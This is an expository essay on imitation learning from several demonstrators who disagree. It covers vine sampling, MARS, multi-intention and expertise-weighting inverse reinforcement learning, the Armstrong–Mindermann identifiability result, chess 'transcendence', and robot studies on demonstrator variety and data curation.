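A standard recording shows what a demonstrator did at each moment but not what else they might have done. In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that such data fit two demonstrators equally well. The first could have gone either way at each moment and happened to go left, while the second always goes left in that exact situation and right in a slightly different one.

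They tested how much this matters with an artificial demonstrator that chose at random among four valid kinds of action. Each dataset contained 1,000 recorded actions, spread over 1,000 situations with one action each, 100 situations with 10 each, or 10 situations with 100 each. They then ran each trained policy 1,000 times in situations from its training data. With one action per situation, the policy mostly repeated the recorded action. With 100 actions per situation, it used all four kinds about equally often.

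The researchers therefore propose *vine sampling*, which returns to the same situation several times and asks the demonstrator to choose again. They tested it on a simulated robot unloading boxes from a truck, with a planning program as the demonstrator. In one example, ten samples from a policy trained this way reached three of the four possible grasps, while ten samples from a normally trained policy all approached the same one. Collecting the data took about 30 times as much computation, and the method may be unnecessary with enough ordinary data. In the artificial test, the one-action policy matched the others after training on 100,000 recorded actions, because it could learn from what the demonstrator did in similar situations.

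Vine sampling is hard to use with people, since nobody can return a patient to the moment before an operation. It would also miss differences between experts who each keep to their own style. To record those differences, researchers have to show the same case to several experts, as the Dutch liver panel did.

### Keeping variety only at decision points

A driver who has already chosen a side of the obstacle no longer needs the other option. Jia and colleagues designed MARS to keep variety where demonstrators diverge and drop it elsewhere. Normal flow policies start from pure noise at every moment. MARS starts from a mixture of noise and the robot's own recent actions:

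$$\text{start} = (1-w)\times\text{recent actions}+w\times\text{noise}$$

A small network sets the weight $w$ between 0 and 1 according to the situation. When $w$ is near 0, the robot more or less continues what it was doing, and when $w$ is near 1, it behaves like an ordinary flow policy. On the course with four passages, the weight is high at the junction and low in the narrow gaps.

To train this network, the program finds moments in the recordings where the recent actions were similar and measures how much the next actions differed. It penalises a weight that spreads the starting points less than those next actions differed, while the rest of the training pushes the weight down. On real robots, MARS kept about as much variety as a normal flow policy and took about 5 milliseconds to choose an action instead of 28.

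But a large spread of next actions doesn't always reflect a real choice. Where demonstrators are clumsy, their actions will also spread out, and MARS will preserve that spread as if it were useful. The measure also compares moments by recent actions and ignores what the demonstrators saw. Two drivers who have been going at the same speed may then act differently because one light is red and the other is green.

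A policy can also lose some of the ways of acting it learned after imitation ends. Engineers often improve a trained policy with reinforcement learning. Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues report in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) that this often leaves the policy with only one way of acting. They prevent this with a bonus, like the one in *InfoGAIL*, that rewards the policy when an observer can tell from the situations it reaches which way of acting it is using.

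The size of the bonus determines how much success the policy will give up for variety. Suppose one way of acting succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%. Using each half of the time succeeds 85% of the time, which is 5 percentage points less than always using the better one. If the bonus for having two distinguishable ways outweighs that loss, the policy will do better in training by keeping both.

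### Faithful copies of worse choices

Reproducing several ways of acting does not show that they are equally good, because none of the imitation methods compares the results of those actions. If everyone who passed the obstacle on the right later hit a wall that the recordings didn't include, a perfect imitator would still go right half the time.

Balagopal and colleagues compared patients' outcomes before recommending that software adapt to each physician. Among 199 patients, they found no significant difference between the four physicians in how often signs of the cancer returned or in severe side effects, and they concluded that there was no compelling reason to make physicians draw identical outlines. But signs of the cancer returned in only 37 patients, so the study could easily have missed an important difference. The physicians' patients also differed in hormone treatment and radiation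 dose. Four of the five patients with severe bowel problems had the same physician, which could be chance or a reason not to copy that physician's outlines.

Ways of doing a task that are equally good for the demonstrators may not be equally good for the machine. In one task Zhang and colleagues studied, a robot could turn an object in four ways, and the demonstrations covered all of them about equally. Their method restored a way that ordinary training had lost, but the robot succeeded in only 40% of its attempts to turn the object that way, compared with more than 80% for the two ways it had used most before. There were few attempts, and the researchers think the robot was still learning. Until it improves, it would do better to avoid that way.

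## Can a machine infer why its demonstrators differ?

A car can learn to pass an obstacle on either side without learning why its demonstrators chose different sides. Some methods try to infer the reason from the recordings. Multi-intention methods assume that all the demonstrators are competent but have different goals, while expertise-weighting methods assume that they share the same goal but differ in skill.

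### A 70–30 split

Suppose we record 100 drivers passing the obstacle once each, and 70 go left and 30 go right. A common way to turn such data into a reward function is the noisy-choice or *Boltzmann* model, in which people choose better actions more often but not always:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(b)}}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose the better action. At $\beta=0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they almost always choose the best action. For two options, the formula gives

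$$Q(\text{left})-Q(\text{right})=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}\approx\frac{0.85}{\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, left is better by 0.85, but setting $\beta$ to 1 is only a convention. With $\beta=10$ the difference is 0.085, and with $\beta=0.1$ it is 8.5. If the drivers were perfectly rational, the difference would be zero, because people who never make mistakes would split only over a tie.

Other explanations fit the recordings equally well. Perhaps 70 drivers prefer the left, 30 prefer the right, and nobody makes a mistake. Perhaps the sides are equally good and more people are in the habit of going left. Or perhaps left is better, 40 drivers know it, and the other 60 pick a side at random, so about 30 of them go left by luck. Each explanation gives a 70% chance of a left pass, so recording one pass from each of any number of new drivers could never show which is correct.

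### Assuming different goals

Multi-intention inverse reinforcement learning sorts the recordings into groups and gives each group its own reward function. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version, by Babes and colleagues (2011), in which the user has to choose the number of groups. The program starts with a rough guess at each group's reward function. It then estimates how likely each recording is to belong to each group, adjusts each group's reward function to fit the recordings that probably belong to it, and repeats both steps. This procedure is called *expectation-maximisation*.

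For example, suppose group A's current policy goes left 90% of the time and group B's goes left 20% of the time. One driver passes three obstacles and goes left, left and right. This has probability $0.9\times0.9\times0.1=0.081$ under A's policy and $0.2\times0.2\times0.8=0.032$ under B's. If the groups are equally large, the recording has a 72% chance of belonging to A, so it counts mostly towards A's reward function in the next step.

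Choi and Kim published a method in 2012 that infers the number of groups, and Bighashdel and colleagues extended the idea to reward functions represented by neural networks. They use a rule called the *Chinese restaurant process*. Each new customer joins a table with a probability proportional to the number of people already sitting there, or sometimes starts a new table. If there are $M$ recordings in total, and $M_k$ of the others are in group $k$, the probabilities for the remaining one are

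$$P(\text{join group } k)=\frac{M_k}{M-1+c}, \qquad P(\text{start a new group})=\frac{c}{M-1+c}$$

If 70 other drivers are in one group, 29 are in another and $c=1$, the last driver has a 70% chance of joining the larger group, a 29% chance of joining the smaller one and a 1% chance of starting a new one. The program then weights these chances by how well each group's policy fits the driver's recording, so a driver who does something very unusual can still end up in a new group.

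Bighashdel and colleagues tested this on artificial grid worlds with between one and six true reward functions. When they fixed the number of groups at two or five, imitation was worse if that number was wrong. Inferring the number made the results less sensitive to the true one. But larger values of $c$ produced more groups, and values between 0.5 and 1 worked best. The researchers could identify that range because they knew the true reward functions, whereas someone with recordings of real drivers would have to choose $c$ without knowing them.

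The method also assumes that each demonstrator acts optimally for some reward function, which leaves little room for mistakes. If the 30 drivers went right because of an outdated map, the method would infer a reward function that favours going right. A machine that adopted that reward function would keep going right even after someone corrected the map.

### Separating the task from the style

Giving every group a separate reward function ignores what the groups have in common. All 100 drivers presumably want to avoid the obstacle, whichever side they choose. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, therefore split the reward for strategy $i$ into a shared part and a personal part:

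$$R_i=R_{\text{task}}+w_i\,R_{\text{style},i}$$

In multi-style reward distillation, training penalises large style rewards, so whatever helps explain everyone's behaviour tends to end up in the task reward. The method requires a strategy label for each recording and assumes that every demonstrator is at least nearly optimal at the task.

In one test, 20 simulated demonstrators balanced a pole on a moving cart, differing mostly in the angle at which they held it. The learned task reward was highest when the pole was nearly upright, and its correlation with the true task reward was 0.998. A standard method that learned one reward function from all the recordings reached only 0.51. The learned style rewards were also easy to interpret, as one favoured a lean to the left and another a lean to the right. In a harder task, where a simulated robot hopped or crawled forwards, the correlation was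 0.943, compared with 0.89 for the standard method.

Chen and colleagues then asked ten people to guide a robot arm through three table tennis strokes: push, slice and topspin. The robot learned all three and hit 83% of the balls. However, the participants used different strokes because the researchers told them to. The simulated demonstrators likewise differed because the researchers had trained them on a task reward plus a reward for being different, the same form as the equation above. These experiments show that the method can separate task from style when style is already known to cause the variation.

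With other demonstrators, the style reward could encode mistakes as style. If one driver always brakes too late, a style reward for late braking will fit that driver's behavior perfectly. A mistake that every driver makes, such as braking too late, will probably end up in the task reward instead. Chen and colleagues suggest that adding a personal term to the task reward might be a way to model suboptimal people.

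*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) takes a very similar approach to the table tennis study. For each demonstrator $i$, it adds a parameter $\beta_i$ for how reliably the person chooses and a network $\varepsilon_i$ for how the person's apparent reward departs from the shared one. It treats $\varepsilon_i$ as a bias to remove, while the table tennis study treats its personal term as a style to reproduce. Recordings can show that a driver consistently favours the right, but the researcher decides whether to call that style or bias.

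### Assuming different expertise

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, start from a single optimal policy $\pi^*$. Their method, ILEED, models each demonstrator as a mixture of this policy and random choice. If there are $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions, then

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

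Here $\rho_i(s)$ is the expertise of demonstrator $i$ in situation $s$. A demonstrator with an expertise of 1 follows the optimal policy, and one with an expertise of 0 picks actions at random. Each recording is labeled with who made it but not with how good that person is. The program searches for the policy and the levels of expertise that together make the recordings most probable.

A machine that infers why its demonstrators differ can combine their strengths. Beliaev and colleagues created three artificial demonstrators, each an expert in one of three grid tasks. In the other two tasks, each acted at random 99% of the time. The best demonstrator earned an average reward of 0.44, and the policy learned from all three earned 0.70. But when every demonstrator was expert in all three tasks, the learned policy earned 0.89, slightly less than the demonstrators' 0.94.

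The gains were smaller with human data. Six people of varying ability used a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. Averaged over seven combinations of their recordings, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time, compared with 61.6% for a strong form of behaviour cloning. With all six people's recordings, both methods succeeded 78% of the time. Beliaev and colleagues also applied ILEED to online chess endings with only kings and pawns. They divided the players into five groups by rating but didn't give ILEED the ratings. Its expertise estimates ranked the groups correctly, from 0.9207 for the weakest to 0.9329 for the strongest.

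ILEED would treat a consistent minority of equally good drivers as if they chose at random. Suppose each of the 100 drivers passes the obstacle ten times, with 70 always going left and 30 always going right. In ILEED's model, even a driver with no expertise takes the optimal side half the time, so the model can't represent a driver who reliably takes the other side. The best fit is an optimal policy that always goes left, with an expertise of almost 1 for the 70 drivers and almost 0 for the 30. This gives each minority driver's ten passes a probability of only $0.5^{10}$, or about one in a thousand, but making right the optimal side would fit even worse because 70 drivers would then get that low probability instead of 30.

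In three of their four experiments, Beliaev and colleagues gave each demonstrator a single level of expertise across all situations. With expertise modeled this way, a driver who went right at the obstacle would also have less influence on how the car behaves at junctions.

A different problem arises if every driver goes left on 70% of passes. They could all be perfect experts whose optimal policy is to go left 70% of the time. Or the optimal policy could be to always go left, and each driver could have an expertise of 0.4, since $0.4+0.6\times0.5=0.7$. Beliaev and colleagues recognise this ambiguity and prove that the program can still recover the optimal policy under certain conditions, one of which is that it already has the correct description of which skills each situation requires.

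### Two shared policies and a question for an expert

In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan and colleagues replace ILEED's random choices with a shared suboptimal policy, so $\alpha_i$ is the share of demonstrator $i$'s data that comes from the optimal policy. With $\alpha_i$ set to 0, the model can represent a driver who reliably goes the wrong way.

The program first learns to guess which demonstrator each recorded action came from. In the model, demonstrators differ only in how much they use each policy, so an action that is much more typical of one demonstrator than another is a clue to which policy produced it. The program gives each action a score $f$, its estimated probability of coming from the optimal policy, and re-estimates $\alpha_i$ as the share of demonstrator $i$'s actions that score above 0.5. It then repeats both steps.

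This procedure can separate two kinds of behaviour without showing which is better, so Pan and colleagues ask an expert to check the labels of five recorded actions. If the expert disagrees with most of them, the researchers swap all the labels. Checking one action worked about as well as checking five. They then use reinforcement learning to train a new policy, with a reward of $-\ln(1-f)$ for each action, where $f$ is the action's score. An action with a score of 0.99 earns 4.6, and one with a score of 0.01 earns 0.01.

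They tested the method on four simulated robots, with six demonstrators for each. The table shows the total reward for two of the robots:

| Robot and range of $\alpha_i$ | Behaviour cloning | ILEED | New method | Adversarial imitation of optimal data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 0.1 to 0.9 | 1,342 | 1,428 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| Ant, 0.05 to 0.15 | 1,473 | 1,377 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| Walker, 0.1 to 0.9 | 308 | 440 | 3,959 | 3,703 |
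| Walker, 0.05 to 0.15 | 437 | 605 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

The new method did about as well as a program that received only the optimal data, even when about 90% of the data was suboptimal. The comparison with ILEED and behaviour cloning is a bit unfair to them, because they can't practise in the simulator. The new method's estimates of $\alpha_i$ were off by less than 0.004 on average when the true values were spread out. When the true values were all low, the method overestimated them by up to 0.13 on average.

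The demonstrators in these tests were mixtures of a fully trained program and a partly trained one. In the ant test, the fully trained program scored about 6,800 and the partly trained one about 1,300. There was therefore a good policy and a bad one, so the model was correct by construction.

The program could cleanly separate the 70 drivers who always go left from the 30 who always go right, but the expert's answer would determine which group had an $\alpha_i$ near 1 and which had one near 0. If the expert prefers the left, the car will get almost no reward for passing on the right. An expert from the minority would leave the majority's style with almost no reward instead. An expert who thinks both sides are fine can't say so, because the program can only keep the labels or swap them. With Chalmers's two surgeons, whoever answered the question would decide whether plaster counted as a mistake.

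Real demonstrators may differ in both quality and style. The method allows only two kinds of behaviour, so if style is the more conspicuous difference, it may separate two styles and label one suboptimal.

### Using limits on error instead of counting heads

A mistaken majority can easily mislead a method that looks for the most probable explanation of the recordings. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods tend to give higher rewards to whatever people do most often. It proposes that the user instead state how far each demonstrator could be from optimal. The program then rules out any reward function under which a demonstrator would exceed their limit.

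Let $d$ be how much better left is than right, and suppose we are sure that no driver loses more than 0.1 by choosing the worse side. The drivers who go left show that $d\ge-0.1$, and those who go right show that $d\le0.1$. The two sides therefore differ in value by at most 0.1, whether the split is 70 to 30 or 99 to 1.

This is the argument from expert disagreement in mathematical form. The limit of 0.1 represents the premise that the experts are nearly optimal. But we chose that limit, and if we instead allowed the right-hand drivers to lose up to 0.5 and assumed that the left-hand drivers were perfect, $d$ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

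Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20×20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible score under the learned reward function, so a perfect result would be 0. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. For a standard method based on the Boltzmann model, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. With 20 demonstrators, only one knew how to use any given portal and the other 19 ignored it, so the majority was wrong at every portal. The researchers acknowledge the method's main weakness, which is that people often don't know what limits to set, and suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them gradually.

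### Why behaviour alone isn't enough

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that even a cleverer program couldn't work out why demonstrators differ just by observing them. The paper describes a person as a reward function $R$ together with a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all of the person's skills, biases and false beliefs. The program observes only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$, and has to infer both $R$ and $p$ from it.

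For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. A driver who always goes right might want to go right and be perfectly rational, which is how a multi-intention method would interpret the recordings. The driver might want to go left and reliably do the opposite, which is roughly the suboptimal policy of Pan and colleagues. Or the driver might not care and go right by reflex, as when habit settles a tie. These explanations all fit the recordings perfectly, as do endless others. Watching the driver for longer won't help, because the proof already assumes complete knowledge of what the driver would do in every situation.

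Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour would probably not pick out the realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write out the explanation. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. "This person wants to do exactly what they do" adds almost nothing to that description, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. A realistic account would probably be longer, because it has to include all the person's biases and how strong each one is. Simplicity also does little to distinguish a realistic account from its opposite. If we reverse everything the person wants and make the planner pursue the reverse of whatever it is given, the behaviour stays the same and the account is about as simple as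 before.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic accounts are more complex, and they give informal arguments for this. Even without this conjecture, we can't use simplicity to determine whether people want something or its opposite.

We often agree about when someone has made a mistake. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, we can do this because we share *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that can't be learned from observation alone. If a driver hits a wall, for instance, we assume the driver didn't want to. The methods in this section also need such assumptions, and they give different results for the 30 right-hand drivers because they use different ones.

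### When several experts reveal a shared reward

Suppose we do assume that the experts share a reward function and that we know how noisy their choices are. The reward function can still be ambiguous, because people choose actions partly for what comes later. In the Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$, a 70–30 split means that

$$r(\text{left})-r(\text{right})+\gamma\,\big(V_{\text{after left}}-V_{\text{after right}}\big)\approx0.85$$

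Drivers might like the left side itself, or they might go left because it leads to a faster road.

A second group of drivers in different circumstances can settle this. Suppose roadworks send everyone in the second group onto the same slow road, whichever side they choose, so the second term is zero for them. If they split evenly, the first group's preference came entirely from the road ahead. If they still split 70 to 30, it came entirely from the side itself.

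Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact condition for recovering the reward function from experts' policies. For two experts and $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, they build a matrix from the experts' transition probabilities and discount factors. The policies determine the reward function up to an added constant if, and only if, the matrix's rank, the number of independent constraints it provides, is $2|\mathcal{S}|-1$. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. In some cases it is enough for the experts to differ in patience, which the discount factor measures, since a patient driver gives more weight to later rewards than an impatient one does.

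No number of experts is enough when part of the situation changes independently of everything else, including what anyone does. For example, drivers can't affect whether it rains, so their choices can't show how much they dislike rain itself. This may not matter, because the machine can't affect the rain either. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which an incomplete reward function is still good enough to train an optimal policy for a new environment.

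Knowing the value of one policy can also help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports van der Laan and colleagues' result that the reward function is fully determined if a known policy has an expected reward of zero in every state. In the one-step version of our example, if going right is worth 0 and $\beta=1$, going left is worth 0.85.

These results assume a particular kind of planner, so they don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. They also assume that the experts share a reward function, but when two surgeons disagree, we don't know whether they do. If no single reward function fits both surgeons, at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but we can't tell from the mismatch whether the surgeons want different things or one of them is making a mistake.

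### Evidence from outside the recordings

To find out why the drivers differ, we could have them pass the obstacle again, compare the results of each side, change the circumstances, or ask them. Here is roughly what we should expect under four explanations of the 70–30 split:

| Evidence | Left is better, with random slips | Different preferences | Tie, with stable habits | Left is better, but some drivers believe otherwise |
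|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same driver passes again | Same side 58% of the time | Same side | Same side | Same side |
| We assign sides at random and measure safety and delay | Left does better | Perhaps no difference | No difference | Left does better |
| We add a small delay to each driver's usual side | A few more switch | Most stay | Most switch | Most stay |
| We ask whether they would mind using the other side | Right-hand drivers wouldn't | Yes | No | Yes, for a reason we can check |

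Outcomes are the best evidence of error, as in the study of radiologists, but only if everyone agrees on what to measure. If the left route is faster and the right route has a nicer view, measuring only delay will make people who go right for the view look incompetent.

Changing the circumstances helps separate habits from preferences. A driver who doesn't care which side to use should switch to avoid even a short delay, while someone with a preference should switch only when the delay outweighs it. By gradually increasing the delay, we could measure how strong the preference is. But a driver with a deep habit might not notice the delay and would then look like someone with a strong preference.

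Asking demonstrators is easy, though people can be wrong about themselves, like the students who failed to recognise their own driving. Pan and colleagues ask an expert whether particular actions have the right label, which assumes that one kind of behaviour is worse. Asking each demonstrator whether they would object to the alternative, and why, would be more informative. Chalmers's British surgeon would certainly have objected to plaster. If his reason was that plaster wastes muscle, a trial could measure how much muscle patients lose, and Chalmers could say how much he would mind losing it.

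## Does variety among demonstrators help or harm the learner?

Engineers often train on all the recordings together without knowing why their demonstrators differ. Whether this helps should depend on the reason for the differences. Independent mistakes should largely cancel out, because most demonstrators won't make the same one. But different strategies may combine into one that doesn't work, as when averaging left and right steering sent a car into an obstacle.

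### Outplaying the teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models on games from the online server Lichess, leaving out players above a certain rating. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without seeing the board or being told the rules. The model limited to players rated up to 1000 and the one limited to players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. A player rated 1500 should score about 95% against one rated 1000. The researchers call it "transcendence" when a model outperforms everyone it learned from.

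The effect depended on a setting called *temperature*, written $\tau$. If the model gives move $a$ a probability of $p(a)$, it plays that move with probability

$$p_\tau(a)=\frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of $\tau=1$, the model plays each move with the probability it assigns to the players choosing it. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that imitates the players perfectly can't beat the best of them at this temperature if they all contribute equally in every position, because its average result is the average of theirs. At a very low temperature, the model nearly always plays the most common move, which amounts to a vote among the players.

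Suppose that 40% of players find the only good move in a position, and the rest are spread evenly over six bad ones. The model finds the good move 40% of the time at $\tau=1$, 73% at $\tau=0.5$ and practically always at $\tau=0.1$. (The chess models did best at 0.001.) But the vote works only because the mistakes are scattered:

| What the players do | Model plays a good move at $\tau=1$ | At a very low temperature |
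|---|---|---|
| 40% play the good move, 10% play each of six bad moves | 40% | 100% |
| 40% play the good move, 60% play the same bad move | 40% | 0% |
| 30% play each of two equally good moves, 40% play the same bad move | 60% | 0% |

In the last row, most players choose well but split their votes between two optimal moves, so the bad move gets the most votes. Having several good options can therefore make a vote less reliable. If few players chose the bad move, the vote would do no harm, but the model would nearly always play whichever good move was slightly more common.

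The model trained only on players rated up to 1500 did not outplay its teachers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. The weaker players' moves were indeed more varied in common positions, but many of these positions come from the opening, where different moves may all be good, so the measure includes differences in taste as well as errors. The three groups of teachers also differed in strength, so the comparison can't show that variety alone made the difference.

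There is better evidence that the models gained by avoiding blunders. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, and most of the benefit came from large gains in a few positions. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions human experts couldn't.

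Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the vote with simulated experts, whose mistakes they could control. Each expert knew a random 20% of the facts about a fictional world and had false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly. About 20 experts were right about any given fact, and the other 80 were mostly wrong in different ways.

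Real people often share misconceptions, but a model can still learn the right answer if experts mostly write about what they know. Suppose that 10 specialists each write 50 reports on a rare fracture and 90 other doctors each write one. The specialists are outnumbered nine to one but supply 500 of the 590 reports. Abreu and colleagues call this *skill selection*, and in their simulations it could produce high accuracy even when each expert knew only a small fraction of the facts. The mixture of grandmaster models also depended on choosing whom to follow. Selection requires experts who are good at different things.

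### Six operators against one

In robotics, a well-known comparison seemed to favour a single teacher. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, collected 200 demonstrations of each task from one experienced operator. For most of the tasks, they also collected 300 from six operators, of whom two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. They trained simulated robots by ordinary behaviour cloning and by a version with memory, which takes account of what happened earlier in the task. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts:

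| Task | Cloning, one operator | Cloning, six operators | With memory, one operator | With memory, six operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a can | 95.3 | 86.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Put a square nut on a rod | 78.7 | 52.7 | 84.0 | 78.0 |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | 17.3 | 11.3 | 71.3 | 65.3 |

The robots usually did worse when they learned from the six operators than from the single operator, even though they had 50% more demonstrations. But four of the six were less skilled than the single operator, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of skill.

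Mandlekar and colleagues also trained robots on each skill group separately, with 100 demonstrations from each. For the square nut, ordinary cloning succeeded 58.7% of the time with demonstrations from the best pair of operators and 22.0% with those from the worst pair. Adding the worst pair's demonstrations to the best pair's lowered the success rate of ordinary cloning from 58.7% to 46.7%, but raised that of the version with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%. Perhaps memory helps a robot keep to the strategy it has started.

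The version with memory could also represent several possible actions at once. When the researchers made it predict a single action, its success on the hammer task with six operators fell by 58%. This suggests that blending different actions was part of the problem, though some of the six operators' actions may also have been clumsy.

A fairer test would compare one operator with several of equal skill. Even that is difficult because, as *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) points out, pooling recordings at a fixed total simultaneously changes the number of operators, which operators appear, and how many demonstrations each provides.

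Some differences between operators may also come from their equipment. *The Missing Touch* (2026) reports that giving remote operators more detailed touch feedback made their movements more consistent, including when the researchers pooled everyone's demonstrations. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) describes how an operator who reacts to something the robot can't sense may look inconsistent to the learner. Neither kind of inconsistency would show that the task has several good policies.

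### Different paths and different speeds

In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways in which operators differ. Operators may take different paths, as when one reaches for an object from the left and another from the right, or they may follow the same path at different speeds. Shi and colleagues regard different paths as strategies worth keeping and different speeds mostly as noise.

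Differences in speed matter because many robots predict a short sequence of movements at once. Suppose two operators move a cup along the same 20-centimetre line, one at 10 centimetres a second and the other at 20. After one second, the first is halfway and the second has finished. A robot trained to predict the next second of movement is given two different answers for the same picture, even though the operators agree about where the cup should go.

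The researchers trained a small model to predict the usual speed from camera images. They then slowed down or sped up each recorded movement to match that speed as closely as possible, without changing its path. They didn't use a single speed for every movement, which would have been simpler, because robots need to slow down for delicate steps such as inserting a plug.

Shi and colleagues tested this on four tasks with a real robot, scoring each attempt from 0 to 1 by how much of the task it completed:

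| Task | Original speeds | Corrected speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Pour water | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Fold shorts | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Make a sandwich | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Wipe a table | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The average rose by 15%, or 7 points on a 100-point scale. Using two and a half times as much data in the first stage of training had given the same improvement.

Removing the variety in speed helped, but the researchers didn't test removing the variety in paths, so the experiment doesn't show that variety in paths is useful. Slow movements can also reflect hesitation or lack of practice, in which case the correction removes differences in skill as well as style. Differences in speed can also matter. Shi and colleagues say that their method can't handle table tennis, where speed affects what happens to the ball. For drivers, speed can reflect how they weigh time against safety.

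The study found clear benefits from varying the situations that a robot trains on, which is separate from varying the demonstrators. With the same number of demonstrations, a robot scored 0.46 when the demonstrations came from the full range of tasks, 0.36 when they came only from the most relevant tasks, and 0.33 when they came from a tenth of the settings.

### How much variety is too much?

*Geometric Entropy* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested variety in paths directly. A program generated the demonstrations in simulation, so the researchers could vary the path without relying on operators of different skill. Before reaching for an object, the arm had to pass through a point on a circle above the object. The arm came almost straight down in every demonstration when the circle's radius was zero, while a larger radius let it approach in a wide curve from any direction.

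Their measure of variety first removes differences in where the object is, how it is turned and how far away it is. It then combines how many independent ways the shapes of the paths vary, $d_{\text{eff}}$, with how much they vary in total:

$$H_G=\ln d_{\text{eff}}+\ln(\text{total variance})$$

When the robot had to stack cubes, $H_G$ was 2.90 for straight descents, 3.00 for wide curves that all came from the same direction, and 3.67 for wide curves from any direction. An unusual strategy therefore adds little variety if everyone uses it.

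For robots that learned each task from scratch in simulation, success tended to rise and then fall as the demonstrations became more varied. When the demonstrations follow nearly the same path, a robot that drifts away from it has no example of how to recover. When the paths differ too much, the robot may choose the wrong one or combine two that don't fit together. The best level of variety was lower when there were more demonstrations. For a model that had already been trained extensively, success fell more or less steadily as variety increased.

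On a real robot, success at stacking cubes peaked at an $H_G$ of about 3.3. For putting a toy panda in a basket and opening a drawer, success fell steadily as $H_G$ rose. Luo and colleagues explain all these results by how well the learner has already mastered the task, since a learner that can cope with unexpected positions gains less from seeing other paths. This explanation is plausible, but it could fit a rise, a fall or a peak. A stronger test would be to predict the best level of variety for a new task before training.

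Sirigiri, de Lara and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about variety in *Diversity You Can Actually Measure*. They compared subsets of demonstrations selected for variety with random subsets of the same size. Training on the varied subsets gave clearly better results at moving a can. It made little difference on the square nut task when there were few demonstrations, and the results were sometimes slightly worse on the hammer task. On three of four real tasks, training on a varied subset gave better results than training on the full dataset.

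Across their simulated tasks, variety and success had correlations of 0.74 to 1.00. These overstate the case for variety, because larger subsets also tended to be more varied. Sirigiri and colleagues include the camera images in their measure of variety, so demonstrations with objects in different places count as varied, whereas Luo and colleagues deliberately remove such differences. A robot could benefit from seeing a cube in many places but still do worse if people reach for it in many ways.

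### Dropping demonstrations that succeeded

Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, used a robot's own results to choose which demonstrations to keep. Every demonstration had succeeded. They trained the robot on all of them, had it attempt the task, and trained a second program on those attempts to predict whether an attempt would succeed. They then ran this program on the original demonstrations, discarded those that looked like the robot's failures, and retrained the robot on the rest.

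In simulation, the method raised the success rate by 15 to 35 percentage points on average. For the square nut, the rate rose from about 80% to 94% after the method removed 16% to 67% of the demonstrations, depending on the mixture. The gains were similar on four real tasks. When the robot had to pick a strawberry from a crowded plate, the method mostly removed demonstrations that approached the strawberry from above and kept those that approached from the side. With a marker pen, it removed demonstrations that gripped the edge of the cap.

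A person may be able to pick up a strawberry equally well from above or from the side, but in the experiment one way was harder for this robot to copy. In one simulated task, some demonstrations may have caused problems because the robot's arms blocked its camera. Moving the camera might have made those demonstrations useful again.

The method can also discard too much. Chen and colleagues warn that the robot may have experience of fewer situations, and recommend the method only for the last stage of training. Some strategies may fail because too few people demonstrated them, and adding more examples of those strategies might work better than removing them.

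### One teacher can be better even if both are right

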